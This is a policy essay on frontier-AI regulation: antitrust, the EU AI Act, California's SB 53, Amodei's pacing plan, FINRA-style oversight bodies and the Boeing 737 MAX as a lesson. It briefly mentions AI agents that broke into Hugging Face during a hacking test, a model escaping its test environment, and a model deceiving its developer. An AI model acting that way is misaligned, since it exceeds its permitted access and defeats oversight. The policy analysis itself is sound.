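So far, antitrust law seems to have slowed cooperation more than stopped it. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement after about a year of work by experts and lawyers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body without an antitrust waiver. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared regulators' attention, but both companies also had commercial reasons to hide their unreleased models and might have made the same choice without antitrust law.

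A slowdown is different because antitrust law does stand in the way of a direct agreement, though it may not be the main obstacle. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking any promise that a waiver allowed it to make. A company that doesn't want to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

Developers could remove some of the legal doubt by asking the Justice Department to review a narrow plan, such as a two-week pause after an independent auditor finds that a model can escape from its test environment. The companies would have one less reason to wait if the department approved the plan, and if it refused, Congress would know what an exemption had to cover.

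## When does coordination need state authority?

A law that orders every developer to delay a dangerous model avoids the antitrust problem. Unlike a consortium, the state can also bind companies that never agreed to a rule, impose fines that a company can't escape by giving up its membership, and demand records. When Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, METR could only report this, but a regulator with the right legal powers could have required the check.

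A law also protects a careful company from being undercut. Suppose a safeguard would save a developer $250 million in accidents and lawsuits but delay a launch by three months, costing $100 million in postponed sales. If a rival launches without the safeguard, the developer loses another $300 million as customers switch. The developer would therefore lose $150 million overall by adopting the safeguard alone, but gain $150 million if the law made everyone adopt it. Such a company can sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard that it doesn't adopt voluntarily.

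### What a public agency costs

In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), Williamson asked why governments do some work through public agencies, which have a reputation for inefficiency. Agency staff earn salaries that depend little on results, follow more procedures than company staff, and are harder to dismiss. They therefore have less reason to cut costs, and they take longer to adapt.

Williamson argued that these features are useful for some work, and his main example was foreign policy. A private firm that conducted diplomacy for a fixed fee could raise its profits by doing the job badly, and the government might not notice until an alliance collapsed. The government needs what Williamson called probity, meaning loyalty and honesty. Salaried officials with secure jobs gain little by doing the work badly and have reason to spend years learning it.

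Deciding whether a company may release a dangerous model seems to need probity too, because an examiner paid a bonus for each quick approval would be unreliable. But Williamson regarded a public agency as a last resort, to be used only after markets, hybrids and private firms have all failed. He also compared it only with feasible alternatives, so a regulator that makes mistakes may still be the best choice available.

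Slow official procedures are worth their cost only when the danger is very large. Suppose official testing delays each model by 60 days, costs its developer and customers $10 million a day, and catches a serious flaw in 1 model out of 200. Finding one flaw then costs $120 billion, so the testing is worthwhile only if the flaw would have caused more harm than that. If the testing took ten days, the cost would fall to $20 billion. A government therefore has good reason to delay only the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, and to hire enough staff to test them quickly.

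### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, although late technical standards postponed other parts of the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

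Independent experts set out the details in a code of practice, which they published in July 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law and created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

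A company that refuses to sign a voluntary pledge has no duties under it, but Meta must still meet the Act's requirements for any covered model it offers in Europe and find another way to prove that it does.

For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish violations of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine developers and order a model off the market. These powers are too new to judge. The Commission must let a developer see and answer its preliminary findings before fining it, so a contested case will probably take much longer than four months. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

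### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what the framework contains. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
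|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who decides which risks are acceptable | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | The developer |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation |
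| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reviews the first year of California's SB 53. Lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets them collect evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

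SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, so their exact wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A company that expects such disputes may write a vaguer framework next time. The Carnegie review therefore lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

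The fines may not deter a large developer. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $30 billion would gain $500 million by skipping a test. In California it would risk a fine of $1 million, which is too little to deter it. The largest European fine would be $900 million, which would deter the company only if it thought the chance of paying was above 56 percent. California's law, SB 53, relies mostly on publicity and on the evidence it provides for later laws.

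Outsiders will find it hard to judge the evidence about incidents because the reports are confidential and California's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The legal definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer. Deception counts only if it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so a company could argue that it need not report such an event. The Carnegie review also concludes that California must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

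### Proposals for federal law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, six House members from both parties released a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would require safety frameworks from developers with revenue above $500 million and fine violators up to $1 million a day. For a month's violation, the company in the example above would pay at most $30 million, far less than it would gain.

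The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for a federal law. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, two of the requirements go beyond California and New York law: regular risk reports and independent outside evaluation. To stop companies from choosing a lenient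 evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

A government agency could act against a developer after any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards

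The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several safeguards against abuse of this power. For example, the agency might need a court's approval first, except in an emergency, and it could not block a model based on its own opinion of the risk.

That last restriction protects developers from hostile officials, but it also means the agency can do little if the developer and the evaluator both overlook a danger. Suppose they both miss 30 percent of dangerous models, and the agency's own tests would independently miss 30 percent. If the agency could act on its own results, the share of dangerous models that got through would fall from 30 percent to 9 percent. The agency would also have more opportunities to block a safe model by mistake or out of spite.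 The framework does not define "significant risk" numerically, so its effect would depend heavily on how courts and evaluators interpreted the phrase.

### Amodei's November plan

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which a government agency must approve before they carry passengers. By November, he wanted the government to supervise models before they became products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of frontier AI development.

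*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a plan that would require companies to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, since a model can be stolen or misbehave before its release. The government could block a training run as well as a launch. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the plan.

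Amodei earlier considered controlling the overall pace by limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI models more capable. He now prefers to block AI models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. The University of Chicago model partly supports this change. In an industry with few firms, a limit on resources can make AGI more dangerous by leaving less for safety work, whereas a threshold gives a company a reason to move resources into safety.

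The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. How much this slows the company depends on how much each new model contributes to research. Suppose a company trains two such models a year, each of which makes its research 20 percent faster than the one before. With a 90-day wait, the company works at the old speed for 180 days a year. It loses 36 days of work at that speed, which the new model can do in 30 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the company back 90 days a year. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little now, and more as AI took over more of the research.

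### Whether the plan would protect its author

*AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December, reports that David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's light approach to AI regulation, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, mainly to keep out competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In September, before he published the plan, Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics accused Anthropic of capture when it argued for regulation.

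Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf wants Amodei to have less power even if his fears are sincere. This is a reason for public officials to write the rules without deferring to any company, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's position.

The details of the plan are partly evidence against capture. A company seeking protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits. But Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. The speed limit would also restrict the leading company most, since a follower would less often train a model that advanced the frontier.

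The power to block training is easier to criticize for favoring established companies. A new company that had spent $1 billion on research would need approval from an agency whose tests and standards its older rivals had helped to develop. Legislators could reduce this advantage by requiring the agency to publish its tests and decide on newcomers' applications by a fixed deadline, and by letting newcomers appeal to a court.

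Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks gave a different answer in September, when he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop pretending they needed permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also thought safety was the companies' responsibility.

Anthropic did go ahead with some limited steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved over 100 more technical staff to safety and security. Amodei described these steps as experiments that the company might not keep.

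These steps suggest that a leading company can show some restraint on its own, but the voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is a rough sign of how much he thinks competition limits a company acting alone. Part of it may also be a bargaining position, since a proposal binds no one until Congress passes it.

### One project instead of several

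The strongest form of hierarchy would be a single project, created by a merger of the leading developers or by a government takeover. It would remove the prisoner's dilemma between them without inspections or fines. In the two-firm example, the payoffs add up to 6 if both firms are careful, 5 if one rushes and 4 if both rush. A single owner would receive the total, so it would do best by being careful in both.

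However, the owner may face the same choice again with a foreign rival, this time with the combined resources of the old competitors and perhaps military reasons to win. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an effort like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that other countries would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. The project could therefore worsen rivalry with China even if it ended rivalry among developers in California.

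A single project would also concentrate power. In his June essay, Amodei noted that soldiers may refuse an unlawful order but an automated army might obey it. If one organisation controlled the only advanced models in a country, its leaders would need fewer people's consent to misuse them, and no competitor could offer the public an alternative. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that centralisation would do more harm than good, largely because of this concentration of power.

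Merging competing developers into a single project might also weaken safety work, because a project with one chain of command may repeat the same mistake everywhere. The merger would be hard to reverse once the developers' staff, secrets and computers were in one place. A government that starts with testing and blocking powers can still create a single project later if those powers fail, so it has good reason to try them first.

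### What regulators have to learn from the companies

Regulators know less about frontier models than the people who build them. Amodei gave this as a reason Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws until 2026, when the dangers became clear enough for stricter rules. SB 53 also depends on companies' expertise. Few experts work outside the companies, and they often change jobs. Since the Carnegie review, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

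An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework in which CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can complete one test every 20 days, and three companies submit models on the same day. CAISI would finish the tests on days 20, 40 and 60, so two of the companies could release their models before their results were ready. A rule that kept each model off the market until CAISI had finished testing it would prevent this, but companies would then have to wait longer because the government had not hired enough people.

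### Political reversal

Governments can change rules more easily than a developer can rebuild its safety programme. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, and the House draft's override of state laws would expire after three years. Companies invest less in compliance when they expect the rules to change, as Bougherara and colleagues argued about environmental rules. Suppose a secure testing site costs $200 million and would save a developer $80 million a year while a law is in force. The site pays for itself if the law lasts three years, but the developer loses $40 million if a new government repeals the law after two.

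The opposite danger is that officials use safety powers for other purposes. The Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions on military use. An agency that could block a training run would have much more leverage, so limits on its discretion matter even to people who want strict regulation.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which made stronger federal rules more likely. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hopes the threat of a veto will lead to a modest law. If no federal law passes, states can continue to act, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, but one election could not remove them all.

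### China and the limits of borders

A state can regulate foreign companies that want to sell to its people. The EU AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, even if they trained them elsewhere. But a company that doesn't need European customers can ignore the Act, and a European official can't inspect a data centre in China.

China plans its own safety standards for AI, and these could reach developers that American and European law can't. Its government already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before launch, although much of that assessment concerns politically forbidden content. The new standards would reassure other countries more if they covered hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and if foreigners could see evidence that Chinese companies followed them. Otherwise, governments may suspect one another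 of not enforcing their rules.

American critics of a slowdown argue that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei replies, with Mowshowitz's support, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down by restricting chip exports. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. In the earlier example, the speed limit delayed a developer by 30 days a year. If China did not wait, a six-month lead would last about six years at that rate, but only two if the delay were 90 days a year. A speed limit that binds only one country therefore becomes harder to sustain as AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks the limit matters most.

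No authority above the two governments can settle this for them. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on agreements to limit nuclear missiles, but that the company gave few details. Training runs are easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count. The two governments have begun with a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't require either side to slow down or let inspectors in.

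## Can a private body backed by government do better?

Some proposals are meant to combine a public agency's authority with a consortium's knowledge. A private body would inspect developers and write rules for them, while the government would give it legal powers and supervise it. The best-known model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers.

### The shadow of hierarchy

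Companies often regulate themselves more seriously when they expect the state to step in if they don't. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, say that such companies act in the "shadow of hierarchy".

In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) studied self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries. Around 2000, the European Commission was considering new laws on PVC, a plastic used in pipes and window frames. The PVC industry promised to phase out some harmful additives and to recycle 200,000 tonnes of waste a year by 2010. It later let European officials join the committee that monitored its progress, and reported beating the recycling target. Heritier and Eckert concluded that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to act together. But evidence from two industries can't show whether a law would have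 achieved more. Paper mills also had a commercial reason to recycle, since waste paper is one of their raw materials.

A government's threat to take work back from industry succeeds only if companies believe it. A government that handed over the work because it lacked expertise has trouble convincing them. It therefore needs to be able to regulate, even if it never has to use that ability.

In the United States, the threat to AI developers grew and then faded within a few months of 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and that OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. In July, Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of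 a New Age*. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, perhaps because they preferred a predictable private regulator to sudden orders from Washington.

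Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that by early September neither model under consideration would have put the government in charge. Both models then lost support. 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang each met the president to object. They feared the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three companies kept planning SAFA anyway, so an immediate threat of regulation can't have been their only reason.

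### How FINRA works

Firms that trade securities for the American public have had to join FINRA or its predecessor since 1983. Before then, they could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

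FINRA writes detailed rules for brokers, including how they must treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. A major change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change can take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years and can demand its records at any time. They can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from operating as a broker. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, partly for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

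A purely voluntary body for AI developers would lack most of these features.

| Feature | FINRA | Voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for firms that deal with the public | A developer can stay out or leave |
| Access to records | Members must hand them over | Members decide what to show, unless they sign a contract |
| Worst penalty | Loss of the right to do business | Loss of membership |
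| Funding | Fees that members can't refuse | Dues that stop when a member leaves |
| Supervisor | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None |
| Antitrust position | Congress authorised the arrangement | Members need to worry about private lawsuits |

### How well brokers behave

Compulsory membership has not kept dishonest brokers out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public register to follow about 1.2 million American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

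Employers punished offenders, but other employers undid some of the punishment by hiring them. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

FINRA's members might have behaved worse without it. The study can't test this because there is no comparison group of similar brokers who deal with the public outside the system. Its definition of misconduct also includes customer complaints that a firm settled, perhaps without having done anything wrong. But FINRA had the records to identify brokers with a history of misconduct and the power to bar them, and it still left many in the industry. It didn't begin making firms with unusually bad records set money aside for possible claims until 2022.

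FINRA's register at least let outsiders find the problem. AI developers have no equivalent.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) found that brokers with serious records often left FINRA's jurisdiction and went on selling financial products under other regulators, such as state insurance departments. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

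### A compulsory body for AI developers

Thomas proposes giving the Frontier Model Forum powers like FINRA's. Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Forum and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join it. Perhaps a dozen companies would qualify. Each would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Companies would lend researchers to the committees that write the rules, and their fees would let the Forum pay market salaries.

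The rules could set minimum testing periods, require outside audits or make companies spend a certain share of revenue on safety. For example, if a model scored above the limit on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and send the Forum the results before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The agency could have the power to sue if the Forum did nothing.

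This would protect careful companies from being undercut, as would any law that binds every developer. The Forum could also update a test as quickly as FINRA makes a minor rule change, and the agency would check the update afterwards.

American constitutional law may slow the Forum's penalties. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body government power unless a public agency keeps control of it. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a law professor's paper on this problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. For this reason, Thomas would give the agency the final say over rules and penalties. But if the Forum had to wait for the agency before suspending a dangerous model, the agency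 would need staff who could decide within hours.

### Certifiers that developers choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to its yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages.

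Ball argues that AI will be a basic technology like the telephone, and that society doesn't hold a telephone company responsible for fraud committed by telephone. Under the present system, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would decide how careful a developer must be, one lawsuit at a time. Competing certifiers could try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI, and would have a reason to keep their costs down.

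A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in. Ball suggests legislators could restrict the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage. Without such a restriction, the victims of a huge attack might get nothing from a certified developer that had followed a bad standard.

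| | Thomas's compulsory body | Ball's licensed certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The Forum, with the agency's approval | Each certifier |
| Who pays? | Developers, through compulsory fees | Private sources, which could include philanthropists and developers |
| Who checks the checker? | The agency, which can overrule the Forum | The commission, which audits certifiers and can revoke their licences |
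| What if a developer stays out? | It breaks the law if it meets the criteria | It remains open to ordinary lawsuits |

The incentive Ball proposes will be weakest for companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year and protects a developer from an expected $300 million a year in liability for misuse of its models. A rich company saves a net $250 million by getting certified. A start-up that would go bankrupt after paying $30 million in claims saves only that amount, which is less than certification costs, so it stays out. It may still join if it needs the certificate to win large customers, and Ball expects reputation to be a strong incentive, but the lack of a certificate wouldn't deter criminals from using its models.

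### How Boeing came to check itself

Both schemes depend on a public supervisor that can tell whether the private body is doing its job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed at this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA has to approve every new type of airliner but doesn't have enough engineers to check all the details, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check them on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

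In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had designed MCAS to make small corrections. In 2016 it let the software move part of the tail about four times as far, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. A congressional committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

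The FAA's independence had weakened too. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing people in this programme had about 45 staff.

Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not pressure them. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. Accident investigators blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA's oversight. Stronger legal powers alone evidently can't rebuild an agency's ability to supervise.

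The lesson also applies to purely public regulation. Amodei wants an agency that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls an "FAA for AI". If that agency hired too few experts, it might end up relying on developers' employees in the same way.

A supervising agency can keep its skills, and learn whether the private body is honest, by repeating some of its tests. Suppose the agency retests one approved model in four, chosen at random, and always detects a dangerous one. If the private body wrongly approves four dangerous models in a year, the chance that the agency catches at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. The agency needs its own testers and computers to do this. It also needs the right to see the developer's original records, because a summary can omit important details, as one from Boeing would probably have omitted the ten-second reaction.

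### Capturing one regulator or shopping among several

Companies can't shop for a lenient checker when one body has a monopoly, but they can try to capture that body. FINRA's predecessor, an association of securities dealers, gave its members too much control. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one-eighth of a dollar. The SEC later found that the association had failed to police its members and made it give the public more say on its board.

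Thomas's safeguards include independent directors, protection for whistleblowers, public comment on new rules and an agency willing to intervene. If all twelve members have a board seat, the board will need at least thirteen independent directors for them to hold a majority, as they do at FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that directors who represent the public can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so even a majority may not be enough. Like SAFA's supporters, Thomas thinks that a newcomer able to build a frontier model can afford to comply, but the largest developers could still write rules that suit themselves.

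Competing certifiers are harder to capture all at once, but a developer needs only one that is lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds. Many bonds with the highest rating later defaulted.

Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers is the threat of losing their licence. If a certifier ignored serious violations by one developer, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. Ball would also have the commission review every licence periodically. He suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies.

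The threat of collective punishment may be too weak to stop certifier shopping. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $40 million a year and a lenient one $10 million, and either certificate provides protection worth $100 million a year. If the commission closes the lenient certifier, its clients lose that protection for one year. Choosing the lenient certifier saves $30 million a year, so a developer will prefer the strict one only if the yearly chance of closure is above 30 percent. If clients lost their protection for three years, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

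Thomas objects that a certifier with few clients would create little pressure among them to behave. He suggests a minimum number of members, which would make Ball's scheme more like his own. But a very large certifier may be too important to close. If five of the six leading developers used the same one, revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits, and the commission might look for an excuse not to revoke it. The commission could more credibly threaten a smaller penalty, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients.

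A different way of paying for the checks would help under either design. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes using only money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what counts as safe, while letting developers pay for shared testing equipment. The government could also assign certifiers at random, as Anthropic suggested for outside evaluators in its June framework. Several certifiers could still try different methods, but developers couldn't pick the most lenient. Developers also couldn't leave a certifier that was slow or wasteful, so the commission would have to control costs itself.
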